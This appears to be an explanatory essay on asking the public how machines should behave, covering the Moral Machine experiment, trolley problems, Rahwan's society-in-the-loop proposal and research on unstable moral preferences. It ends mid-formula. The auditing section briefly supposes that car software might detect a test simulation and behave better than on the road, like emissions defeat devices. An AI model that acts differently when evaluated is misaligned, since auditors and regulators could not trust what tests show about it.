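# Asking citizens how machines should behave: societal values, self-driving cars and the Moral Machine experiment

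## What does it mean to ask citizens how a machine should behave?

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash is certain to kill someone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016, and it remains the best-known attempt to find out how the public wants machines to distribute harm among people. A self-driving car, which much of the literature calls an autonomous vehicle, steers and brakes without a human driver.

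In one of the site's cases, the car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, the man, woman and boy inside will die. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer and moves on to the next case. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

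A case of this kind is an accident dilemma, an imagined crash in which someone must die and the car's action determines who. Three people die either way in this one, so the number of deaths can't decide it. That leaves the victims' ages, the pedestrians' disregard of the signal, any special duty to protect the car's passengers, and any moral difference between causing deaths by swerving and causing them by staying on course. An engineer, a philosopher, a legislature or the car's buyer could make the decision. The researchers behind the Moral Machine thought that the public should at least have a say.

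### The trolley problem

The dilemma is older than self-driving cars. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill whoever is on the track he picks. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would be trading one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing someone. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by holding that it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that one may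 not aim at. The driver does not need the lone workman to die, whereas the judge's plan requires an execution. Foot came to prefer a different explanation. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so two duties not to injure conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

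Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why most people judge two cases differently when the resulting harms are the same, as Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, first compared a trolley driver with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy person to save five patients. In 1985 she replaced the driver with a bystander who had played no part in directing the trolley. People also use the name more loosely for the scene itself, in which a vehicle could hit either five people or one, and this is usually what they mean when they apply it to cars.

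The Moral Machine takes its scenario from the trolley problem, but it asks visitors only to pick an outcome, not to explain why they treat two cases differently. Nyholm (2023) makes this point in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, drawing on Frances Kamm, who has written at length on the original problem and thinks that many of the car cases miss what philosophers designed the trolley cases to isolate. Foot's answer to her own puzzle therefore does not settle whether a car manufacturer should spare the boy or the pensioners.

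### Deciding in advance

The bystander in a trolley problem has seconds to act, but people who program self-driving cars decide in advance what the car should do. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a car with five passengers that meets a heavy truck veering out of its lane. A head-on collision would kill all five, but swerving onto the pavement would very probably kill an elderly pedestrian. There may not be time for a passenger to take over. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments suggesting that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation, depending on what had distracted them, while a typical accident leaves one or two. The car therefore has to act on instructions that people wrote beforehand. Nyholm and Smids accordingly locate the moral choice at the planning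 stage, when a group of people has time to consider many features of traffic that a trolley case leaves out.

A startled driver who swerves the wrong way and kills a family will often escape prosecution, because the driver acted without forethought or malice. Lin argues that programmers and manufacturers have time to deliberate, so they cannot blame reflexes and have a duty to make better decisions than a surprised human would.

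Citizens who say how a machine should behave are also writing a rule, and a rule changes how people behave. Lin discusses a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet gives the better chance that nobody dies, so it looks reasonable as a single choice. But if every car followed this rule, it would penalize riders for wearing helmets, and some of them may stop wearing them.

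Programmers also have to work with probabilities, whereas Foot could stipulate that anyone on the track would die. A pedestrian may jump clear, and the sensors may have misjudged the truck. Nyholm and Smids insist that moral and legal responsibility cannot be set aside in real traffic, as they can when a philosophy teacher tells students to forget about prison and concentrate on the choice. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that designers choose for the whole range of situations a car will meet. Work to improve how a car behaves in a crash might make it drive worse on an ordinary day, and so kill more people overall.

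All this makes the programmer's decision more serious than the bystander's, but it also makes it possible to consult the public. A manufacturer or regulator can ask people for their views in advance, which a driver cannot do in the second before impact.

### From three surveys to forty million decisions

In 2015 hardly anyone had asked citizens how a machine should behave. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported in *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* that they could easily find public discussion of crashes in which a self-driving car would have to make choices, but no scientific articles on those choices. Experimental ethics, which studies moral judgement with the methods of psychology, had already produced many trolley experiments, and the researchers adapted its methods to cars.

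About 900 people took part in three online surveys in June 2015. They signed up through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and received 25 cents each. Most of the questions concerned a car that could save pedestrians by swerving into a barrier and killing its own passenger. Participants approved of the sacrifice more when it would save ten people than when it would save one, and whether a human driver or the car made the decision had no detectable effect. They were generally reluctant to have the law require the sacrifice, though less so for cars than for human drivers. Three quarters of one group thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but fewer than two thirds expected manufacturers to program cars that way.

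The most widely repeated result concerned buying. Participants were more comfortable with other people riding in self-sacrificing cars than with buying one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues recognised this as a social dilemma, in which most people agree on what would be best for everyone but each has a selfish reason not to do it. The statistical evidence for this gap was weaker than for the other main findings (p = .03), and the sample was young, with a median age of about 30. The researchers called the surveys a first foray. The team published its work in *Science* in June 2016 under the title *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*.

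The Moral Machine went online that same month. Its main builders were Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, two graduate students at the MIT Media Lab. The team chose a public website largely because an ordinary survey can test only one or two preferences at a time, while combining a dozen produces millions of possible crashes. The team also wanted to compare countries. In October 2016 it added an optional questionnaire asking visitors about themselves, and by March 2017 the site was running in ten languages.

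In March 2018, seven months before *Nature* published the Moral Machine results, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, counts hers as the first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

### What people want and what is right

A value is a standard by which people rank outcomes as better or worse. Examples are that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, or that nobody's life counts for less because of their age. Any program that trades one harm against another must give each a weight. Lin points out that science and engineering cannot discover these weights, so people have to set them and, ideally, agree on them.

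A preference is narrower than a value, since it only ranks one option above another. In the brake-failure case, a visitor who keeps the car on course has shown a preference for the outcome in which the passengers live, but that choice alone doesn't show which value led to it. The visitor may have wanted to save the boy, thought that people who ignore the signal should bear the risk, believed that a car should protect its own passengers, or disliked the idea of a machine changing course when doing so would kill someone. Researchers can only begin to separate these explanations by varying the cases and collecting many more choices.

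Elicitation is any method of getting people to reveal or state their preferences. The 2015 surveys used several. Some participants chose between two answers, some moved a slider between protecting the driver "at all costs" and saving the most lives, and some divided 100 points among three programs: always swerve, always stay on course, or pick at random. All of these methods, like the Moral Machine after them, collected stated preferences, which are what people say should happen in a hypothetical case, as opposed to what they do in a real one, such as when they buy a car or are in danger.

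Even a perfect record of such preferences would answer only the descriptive question of what people want, not the normative question of what is right. Lin gives an example in which the two answers may differ. A car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. Many people would spare the girl, who has most of her life ahead of her. Yet the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body with more than 430,000 members, pledges in its code of ethics not to discriminate by age, and Lin argues that having a reason to discriminate does not by itself justify doing so. If everyone chose to spare the girl, someone could still ask whether that choice was right.

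Bonnefon and colleagues, members of the Moral Machine team, denied that polling the public and enforcing the majority's view could resolve the ethics of self-driving cars. They wrote that survey data should inform the rules for cars, "not dictate them". Awad and colleagues hold that policymakers must be aware of public opinion but need not follow it. Their case for asking the public is mainly practical. Self-driving cars could prevent a great many accidents (the 2015 paper cites an estimate of up to 90 per cent), but only if people accept them. If the public found the crash rules repugnant and refused the cars, even a rule that every ethicist endorsed would be useless.

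This argument depends on two claims: that getting safer cars onto the road matters a great deal, and that people would reject cars whose rules offended them. It can hold even if the majority is morally wrong. The first claim is a value judgement that few would dispute. The second is a prediction about behaviour, which choices between imagined victims do not test directly. A visitor who clicks to spare the boy may later buy a car without asking what it would do in the same situation.

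Basl and Behrends distinguish between people who see the Moral Machine as a tool for collecting sociological facts and those who think the combined answers should determine how cars behave. Members of the MIT team have worked on a system that uses voting to do the latter.

Nyholm doubts that survey answers are good premises for conclusions about what cars ought to do. Most people have little experience of self-driving cars, and their attitudes will probably change once they have more. The surveys also record what respondents choose without asking why, while an ethical argument needs reasons that others can examine. Finally, the attitudes are not always consistent, since nobody could seriously defend a rule that everyone else's car should minimise harm while one's own protects its owner. Experience may resolve the first problem, but collecting forty million answers instead of nine hundred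 does not resolve the other two.

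## Why are machines with broad influence said to need society's values?

Iyad Rahwan, one of the creators of the Moral Machine, has made a general argument that machines with broad influence need society's values. He published a first version online in August 2016, two months after the site opened. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that engineers already know how to put a person in charge of an automated system, but that one person's judgement is not enough once the system distributes benefits and burdens across a whole population.

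### From the autopilot to the fleet

Engineers call an automated system "human-in-the-loop" when a person supervises and corrects it, as a pilot oversees an autopilot. According to Rahwan, that person is there to catch mistakes and to be accountable for harm. If a credit-scoring program rejects an adult because of a mistyped age, a human could spot the error from the applicant's photograph, and a drone operator may see that the software has mistaken a civilian for a combatant. Accountability matters because a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it, and nobody has yet found a way to punish an algorithm. The accountable person need not operate the machine. Programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car are also in the loop, although that loop is much slower.

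This works for the autopilot because everyone on board wants the plane to land safely, so the pilot never has to ask whose goals to pursue. Rahwan's first premise is that an expert supervisor is enough when everyone shares the same goals.

His second premise is that some systems are different, such as algorithms that control millions of self-driving cars, filters that influence the political beliefs of millions of citizens, and programs that allocate resources and labour across an economy. The people affected by these systems want different things, and some gain at the expense of others. For example, car software that puts its passengers first may increase the danger to pedestrians. A diligent supervisor could confirm that the software works as its programmers intended without knowing whether it should make that trade-off.

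In Rahwan's view, society must therefore choose between conflicting values, such as security and privacy, or between rival definitions of fairness. It must also decide who benefits and who bears the burdens, for example how passengers and pedestrians should share the safety gains from driverless cars, or how much collateral damage, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare.

The two kinds of system are harder to separate than the autopilot example suggests. A drone operator can recognise a misidentified civilian, but has no special standing to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. A bank clerk can correct an applicant's age without knowing which definition of fairness the scoring program should satisfy. The number of people affected does not separate the two kinds either, since spam filters serve enormous numbers of people and Rahwan treats the users who mark messages as spam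 as ordinary humans in the loop. His premise is more convincing as a claim about questions than about machines. A supervisor is enough when people agree on what would count as an error, but adding more supervisors will not settle a disagreement about that.

### An algorithmic social contract

Rahwan draws on social contract theory to argue that society should settle these matters, rather than the company that built the system. The theory holds that political power is legitimate because the people subject to it consent to it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign enables strangers to cooperate by enforcing their agreements. Later thinkers required the sovereign to carry out the general will and to answer for violations of basic rights. Rahwan regards algorithms that control important parts of people's lives as sovereigns in effect, whether or not a government operates them, so he wants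 them to meet the same conditions.

He summarizes the proposal in a slogan, "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. The plus sign means that the contract adds to human oversight. Somebody must still catch errors and answer for harm, and the contract gives that person an agreed standard to apply.

The loop has three stages. First, the people affected by the system say what they expect of it and negotiate where their expectations conflict, which is hard. Engineers then program the result as limits and trade-offs that the software can apply. Finally, auditors monitor what the system does so that the public and its regulators can revise the terms.

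Rahwan doubts that auditors will learn much from reading source code, because discrimination often arises from the interaction between a program and its data. He proposes testing behaviour instead, for instance by running a car's software through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts too much risk onto pedestrians or cyclists. But the software might detect the simulation, perhaps from a suspiciously high number of ethical dilemmas, and behave better than it would on the road, much as "defeat devices" have helped cars pass emissions tests. Monitoring would therefore have to continue in real traffic.

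Engineers have since taken the idea of a loop literally. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) presents an architecture that treats societal values as engineering constraints and control objectives, on the ground that values otherwise remain aspirational and hard to audit. But control theory cannot supply the target a control system needs, so someone has to choose it, just as someone has to set the temperature on a thermostat.

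In Rahwan's scheme, citizens make their expectations of machines known without voting on every manoeuvre. He compares this to ordinary government, where citizens express their expectations through elections, opinion polls, associations and the press, leave the details to officials, and can replace those officials. Pedestrians have no obvious equivalent of this last power, since they cannot dismiss a car manufacturer. Rahwan calls for government regulation and industry standards to fill the gap, so the algorithmic social contract relies on the ordinary one for enforcement.

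News filters raise a further difficulty because a filter that influences the beliefs of millions of people may also influence the standards they use to judge it. Rahwan accepts that technology changes what people value, as smartphones have changed norms of privacy.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends the premise that such systems govern people. He examines the search engines, social media and online marketplaces through which people now deal with one another. These systems monitor the relations between their users and can reshape them in real time. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, explains that this power goes beyond rewarding or punishing behaviour, because software can determine what its users are able to do at all. Lazar concludes that the companies behind these systems are governing, whether they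 like it or not.

Lazar thinks this power can be used properly if it aims at justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and rests with people who have the authority to use it. He is writing about platforms rather than cars, but his conditions show why a survey of values would not be enough. Even if a manufacturer measured everyone's values perfectly and programmed its fleet accordingly, it would only have evidence about the ends people want. It would still need a procedure through which they could contest its decisions, and it would have to justify its right to make them.

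### The argument from acceptance

The Moral Machine team (Awad and colleagues) also gives a separate, practical reason for asking the public: even the best crash rules are useless if people refuse the cars. They say consumers must be willing to switch from conventional cars, and the wider public must tolerate the new cars on the roads.

This argument is about adoption, whereas Rahwan's is about legitimacy, meaning the right to impose burdens on people. A rule can achieve one without the other. If a manufacturer secretly programs its cars to put buyers' safety ahead of pedestrians' and nobody finds out, the cars may sell very well, and the argument from acceptance gives no reason to object. A contract among everyone affected would give one. Conversely, a rule that a legislature debated openly and passed would be legitimate even if it deterred people from buying the cars.

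Under the argument from acceptance, people also count in proportion to how much they can hinder a machine's adoption. A cyclist who will never buy a self-driving car and cannot keep one off the road counts for very little. And if only acceptance matters, persuading people through advertising may work as well as improving the rules the car follows.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), of the Moral Machine team, write in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that policy experts may use the public's preferences to break a tie, or may reject them, provided they are ready to explain themselves and handle the friction that follows. On this view, public acceptance does not determine right and wrong. Officials need to know what the public thinks, which is a much weaker demand than a contract would make.

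### Could buyers, regulators or existing law decide?

One alternative is to let each buyer choose. The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life* argues for this and warns of "paternalism by design" when engineers decide whether a car should sacrifice its occupant. According to the article, some moral questions are deeply personal, and designers should respect the user's answer as doctors respect a patient's. The analogy works as long as the user alone bears the consequences, but in the case the title describes, the child bears them too.

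Awad and colleagues use a numerical example to show the problem with leaving the matter to the market. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists with program A, or one passenger and 19 cyclists with program B. Both programs save 80 lives, but program A reduces deaths by about four fifths among passengers and three quarters among cyclists, while 79 of the 80 people saved by program B are passengers. A buyer concerned only with personal safety would choose B, and the cyclists have no part in the sale. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and it is a standard reason for regulation.

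*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, found the social dilemma of the 2015 surveys in six online studies, in which people want self-sacrificing cars for others but not for themselves. A free market would give them a result they consider worse, yet they also disapprove of regulations that enforce the sacrifice. This is awkward for Rahwan too, because it is not clear whether society's value is the one people endorse as citizens, the one they would act on as customers, or the one they would let a government enforce.

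Expert regulators already make trade-offs of this sort. Rahwan gives the example of the speed limit. Lowering it slows drivers down but saves lives, and a limit of zero would eliminate accidents but make driving impossible. Regulators look for a balance that society is comfortable with, and they adjust it as they learn. Awad and colleagues argue that intelligent machines, such as self-driving cars, are harder to regulate. Even their programmers may not know how they reach a decision, the machines may keep changing as they learn, and it can be unclear whether a bias comes from the machine's decision process or from the human behaviour it was trained on.

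These obstacles are real, but they would hamper any auditor, including one acting for the public, so they do not show that regulators need the public's values. The choice between programs A and B is a better reason to think they do. A regulator must decide how to weigh cyclists' safety against passengers' safety, and Lin's point that engineering cannot discover such weights applies to regulators too.

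Existing law is a more serious alternative. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose designing AI systems to follow the legal rules that would apply to a human in the same position. In a democracy, legislatures have already negotiated between competing values in public, and courts have tested the results in real disputes. People who disagree about whether an act is right can often agree on how to determine whether it is lawful. Law also has methods for weighing conflicting principles and often obliges officials to give reasons. Kolt and colleagues share much of Rahwan's complaint, since they object that companies now choose the values of AI systems with too little public input or scrutiny. But they start from rules that democratic institutions have already made, rather than calling for a new contract as he does.

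However, they describe compliance with law as a minimum, because law covers only a small part of a community's values and leaves many important moral questions open. It leaves accident dilemmas largely unresolved. The law often excuses a startled driver, as Lin pointed out, so the duties of human drivers offer little guidance on which way a programmed car should swerve.

A legislature could pass a new statute, which would put society in the loop through ordinary institutions. Rahwan would have little reason to object, since he describes modern societies as already working this way in theory. His proposal mainly supplements ordinary lawmaking with technical tools for turning public decisions into software and checking that the software follows them.

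### Lippmann's objection

All of this assumes that the public has something useful to contribute. Rahwan himself raises an objection from the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that it did. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) admits that he spent most of his time watching public business but could not keep up with everything democratic theory expected him to have an opinion on, and that he had never met a president or a professor of political science who could. He compares the public to a theatregoer who arrives in the middle of the third act and leaves before the final curtain, staying just long enough to pick out a hero and a villain. Public opinion, he writes, "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". He thinks that at its best it restrains those who would impose their will by force, so that better-informed people can work out a solution.

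Good intentions do not make up for this ignorance. Lippmann tells of an absent-minded professor who walks into a tree, raises his hat and says, "Excuse me, sir, I thought you were a tree." The professor is polite but wrong about the facts. A visitor to the Moral Machine may similarly apply sound principles to a crash that no real car would face in that form.

Rahwan sees a lot of merit in this, but argues that Lippmann overlooked the public's second role, which is to shape the moral norms by which society judges its experts. Experts can inform those norms, for example by showing that exercise improves health or that recycling protects the environment, but they cannot dictate what people should value. This reply fits the two car programs well, because an engineer can establish that program B would kill 19 cyclists but has no special authority to declare that number acceptable.

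Lippmann had considered the role but rejected it, writing that public opinion has no duty to "attempt justice or impose a moral precept". He thought that there were too many moral codes, and that problems came to the public's attention in the first place because people disagreed about aims. He did not want officials to decide either, because they too are outsiders to most of the problems in which they intervene. He thought the best settlement was one reached by consent among the parties directly concerned. Rahwan's negotiation among stakeholders is closer to this ideal than an opinion poll is. But the passengers and cyclists who will be in next year's crashes cannot negotiate, because nobody yet knows who they are. Legislators, insurers or cycling associations would have to do it for them.

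Lippmann and Rahwan also mean different things by the public's influence. Lippmann is discussing what people can do when asked to take a side, while Rahwan means norms that emerge from social and evolutionary forces, often over long periods. Experts may well have to answer to such norms, but that doesn't mean people can report them on request, let alone by choosing between two pictures of a crash.

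## Why can societies often not say what their values are?

Rahwan's scheme begins with people saying what they expect of a machine, and this step can fail even when everyone is willing to take part. Most people recognise unfair treatment, but few could define fairness precisely enough for a programmer to implement it. Governments would never openly put a price on a life, but the speed limits they set imply one. Many people want one rule for other people's cars and another for their own, and some would change their answer if asked again a week later. Better questions would help with only some of these problems.

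### Turning principles into programs

Rahwan blames part of the difficulty on a cultural divide between engineering and the humanities. Lawyers, ethicists and media theorists are good at noticing when a technology threatens a right or a moral principle, but they cannot always state what they expect instead in terms an engineer can use. For example, a lawyer may object that a car exposes pedestrians to undue risk. To act on this, the engineer needs to know how much risk is undue and how much extra danger to passengers is acceptable to reduce it.

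Rahwan mentions Derek Leben's attempt to turn a principle into a program. Leben started from John Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", in this case without knowing whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben argues that they would pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and an engineer can program a car to follow that rule. But the engineer has to settle matters that a philosopher can leave open. Someone must first rate how bad each outcome is, which means comparing a broken spine with a broken leg as well as with a death. In its simplest form, the rule also ignores how many people suffer the worst outcome, so it would not distinguish between killing one person and killing five.

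Rahwan notes that even a simple notion such as fairness has many mathematical definitions. Suppose a bank's software could predict perfectly who will repay a loan. In one group of 100 applicants, 80 would repay, and in another group of 100, only 50 would. If the bank lends to exactly those who will repay, it treats all reliable applicants alike, but it approves 80 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. If it approves 65 per cent of each group, it must turn away 15 reliable people in the first group and lend to 15 people in the second who will default. Each policy is fair by a definition that people seriously defend, and no program can satisfy both definitions while the groups' repayment rates differ.

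The same problem arises with cars. In Awad and colleagues' numerical example, Program A is roughly fair to passengers and cyclists if fairness means cutting both groups' deaths by a similar proportion. If fairness means an equal risk of death per kilometre, whether Program A is fair depends on how far each group travels.

The public also can't have a view on a trade-off until someone has measured it. Rahwan points out that measuring trade-offs is harder for a car's software than for a speed limit, because engineers make many more design choices. A small change in how closely a car follows the vehicle ahead might shift risk from one group of road users to another through a long chain of causes.

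The last of Rahwan's three gaps is that engineers cannot always describe what a system does in terms that lawyers and ethicists can check against their expectations. A legislator who demanded a fair lending program might therefore never find out which definition of fairness the bank used.

Asking better questions can help considerably. Citizens do not have to define fairness if researchers can show them what each definition would lead to and ask which result they prefer. Accident dilemmas are attractive partly because they replace an abstract principle with a choice between two outcomes. But researchers can only offer such choices once engineers have measured the consequences.

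Rahwan also suggests gauging values without asking anyone, for example by using software to analyse social media reactions when an AI system does something people consider wrong. But this would mostly record objections, which the lawyers could already supply, so the engineer would still not know what people would accept.

### Prices that nobody states

Governments often leave trade-offs unstated, even some that are fairly easy to measure. In 1987 the US federal government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, calculated the gains and losses in states that did so. Speeds rose by only about 2 miles per hour, while fatality rates rose by roughly 35 per cent. In the 21 states with complete data, people saved about 125,000 hours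 of travel for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. The two economists reason that these states must have valued a life at no more than this, since they adopted the higher limit.

No legislature had to announce the figure. It has a sampling error of perhaps a third, and it is meaningful only if the states knew roughly what they were trading. A state that expected no extra deaths did not put a price on anything. Inferring a society's values from its policies is therefore risky, because officials may have avoided looking at the trade-off.

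The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to put a larger bargain of this kind to his students. In a 1985 passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), he asks them to imagine a deity who offers society any gift it likes, as long as it does not save lives. In return, a thousand young men and women, picked at random by the deity, will die horribly every year. Almost all the students refuse, and they are shocked that anyone could ask. Calabresi then asks how this gift differs from the car, which killed about 55,000 people a year at the time.

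The two cases differ in some ways. Drivers, for instance, accept some of the risk themselves, whereas the deity's victims have no say. But the students' shock suggests that many people would reject the bargain if it were offered explicitly, even though they accept something like it every day as a fact of life. Cars came into use gradually, and nobody ever asked the public to approve them along with the deaths they would cause.

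Calabresi had already written about such decisions with Philip Bobbitt in *Tragic Choices* (1978), which takes most of its examples from medical technology. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice, the book calls these decisions tragic because allocating scarce goods can test the values by which a society lives. The reviewer adds that progress may create more of these choices, because the better a society becomes at producing new goods, the more kinds of scarcity it has to manage. Nobody had to ration kidney transplants before surgeons could perform them. Self-driving cars arguably create new choices too, since nobody had to decide in advance whom a startled human driver should hit.

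Psychologists have studied why people react so strongly when someone states the price. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. Weighing a life against money is a "taboo trade-off", while weighing one life against another is a "tragic" one, because both sides are sacred. People who put a price on their children or friendships cast doubt on whether they are good parents or friends, so even making the comparison can damage their standing.

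To test this, Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. In the tragic version, Robert has one liver to give and must choose between Johnny, aged five, and an equally sick boy of six. In the taboo version, he can save Johnny for $1 million or spend the money on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants rated his decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

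In the taboo version, where Robert weighed a child's life against the hospital's budget, average outrage was 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. Thinking for a long time increased outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 in this version, but reduced it from 4.37 to 3.18 in the tragic version, where he had to choose between two children. Participants admired him for agonising over the children, but they were suspicious when he hesitated over the money and judged him more harshly for it, even if he saved Johnny in the end.

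An official who reads these results has a good reason to keep such calculations private. It would be safer for the official to set a hospital's budget or a speed limit without mentioning the lives involved. But then the public could not discuss the trade-off, and nobody would learn what people think of it.

Communities also disagree about what should be for sale. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly annoyed. Socialists also objected more than the others to ordinary purchases.

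On this account, accident dilemmas are tragic rather than taboo because they set lives against lives, which may help explain why so many people have been willing to answer them. But manufacturers also have to decide whether to fit a more expensive sensor, and regulators have to decide whether cars should drive more slowly past schools. These decisions involve trading lives against money and time, and people may refuse to answer questions about them honestly, or at all.

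Rephrasing a trade-off can overcome people's refusal to consider it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. In earlier experiments, he found that people softened their opposition to a market in human organs if he could convince them that it would save lives, that poor patients would get help buying organs and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. Robert's choice would also look different if the $1 million paid for equipment that would save other children. A good question can therefore tell people what the money would buy. But whoever writes the question decides how much to tell them, and a hospital budget can honestly be described both as money and as lives.

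People can give a quick, confident answer without having weighed the two sides. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make a decision easier because people who hold them refuse to consider a trade-off. In two experiments, they found that the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotions it aroused followed different patterns.

### One rule for others, another for oneself

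People may also state their values clearly but not want to live by them. The 2015 surveys had provided some evidence of this, and Bonnefon and colleagues examined it in six online studies of US residents between June and November of that year.

The first two studies measured what people considered right. In Study 1, 76 per cent of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer was 85. In Study 2, 451 people were asked about sacrificing the passenger to save between one and 100 pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of this to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved until it was close to the level in Study 1.

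In Study 3, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, some of them with a co-worker or a member of their family. Imagining a relative in the car made sacrificing the passengers to minimise casualties seem less moral, though the average rating remained above the middle of the scale. However, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the participant and the relative in this way was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with only 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

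Study 4 separated the moral judgement from the purchase more clearly. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among different programs, first by how moral each program was, then by how comfortable they were with other cars using it, and finally by how likely they were to buy it. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. A program that killed a pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures. The danger to themselves put people off, rather than the idea of a car that kills one person to save ten.

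This is a social dilemma, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Bonnefon and colleagues compare such a rule to laws that require parents to immunise their children before school. But the 376 participants in Study 5 did not want such a law for cars. They rated the sacrifice as moral (a median of 70 out of 100), yet their average support for enforcing it stayed below 50 in every scenario. Support was highest when a car's software could save ten people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 33 to 46.

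In Study 6, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a car under such a regulation. The median likelihood was 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated car. A rule for self-driving cars does not bind everyone, because buyers who dislike the regulated car can keep driving an ordinary one. The regulation could therefore increase deaths by delaying the switch to self-driving cars. If self-driving cars prevented 90 of every 100 deaths and the sacrifice rule prevented one more, delaying the cars by one year would lead to as many deaths as the rule would prevent in 90 years.

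It is uncertain how far these results apply to real buyers. The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, the scenarios treated it as certain who would die, and in 2015 nobody could buy such a car. The researchers warn that the large gap in Study 6 reflects opinion at the very beginning of a public debate and may not last.

The participants may have been consistent. Someone can admire people who give a kidney to a stranger without intending to give one or wanting the law to require it. A survey that asks only whether the sacrifice is moral will therefore be misleading. Bonnefon and colleagues also asked about buying the cars and about legal enforcement, and got fairly clear answers. Better wording cannot turn these answers into a single value for engineers to use, because someone still has to decide which answer should count. Another survey asking people to decide that would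 have the same problem, since they might answer differently as citizens and as customers.

### Answers that change

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether each person has a definite answer to a moral question by asking people the same questions up to ten times in two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Nineteen people in a first study and 52 in a second answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

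When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, almost everyone chose that patient every time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, people departed from their own usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of cases. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs. Haste does not seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, and when a window asked them to confirm a decision, they changed it less than 2 per cent of the time.

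In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The researchers described each patient by eight facts, including years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list, past drinking and violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session.

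The researchers measured "response instability", which is how often a person departs from their usual answer to the same case. Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten has an instability of 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, depending on the pair. These figures are more serious than they look, because the measure cannot exceed 50 per cent. A person who decided ten answers by tossing a coin would score only about 38 per cent on average, since one side usually comes up more often by chance.

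Instability was greater in hard cases. To measure how hard a case was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues assumed that each participant gives every fact F a weight β, and estimated the weights from that person's other choices with the formula

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

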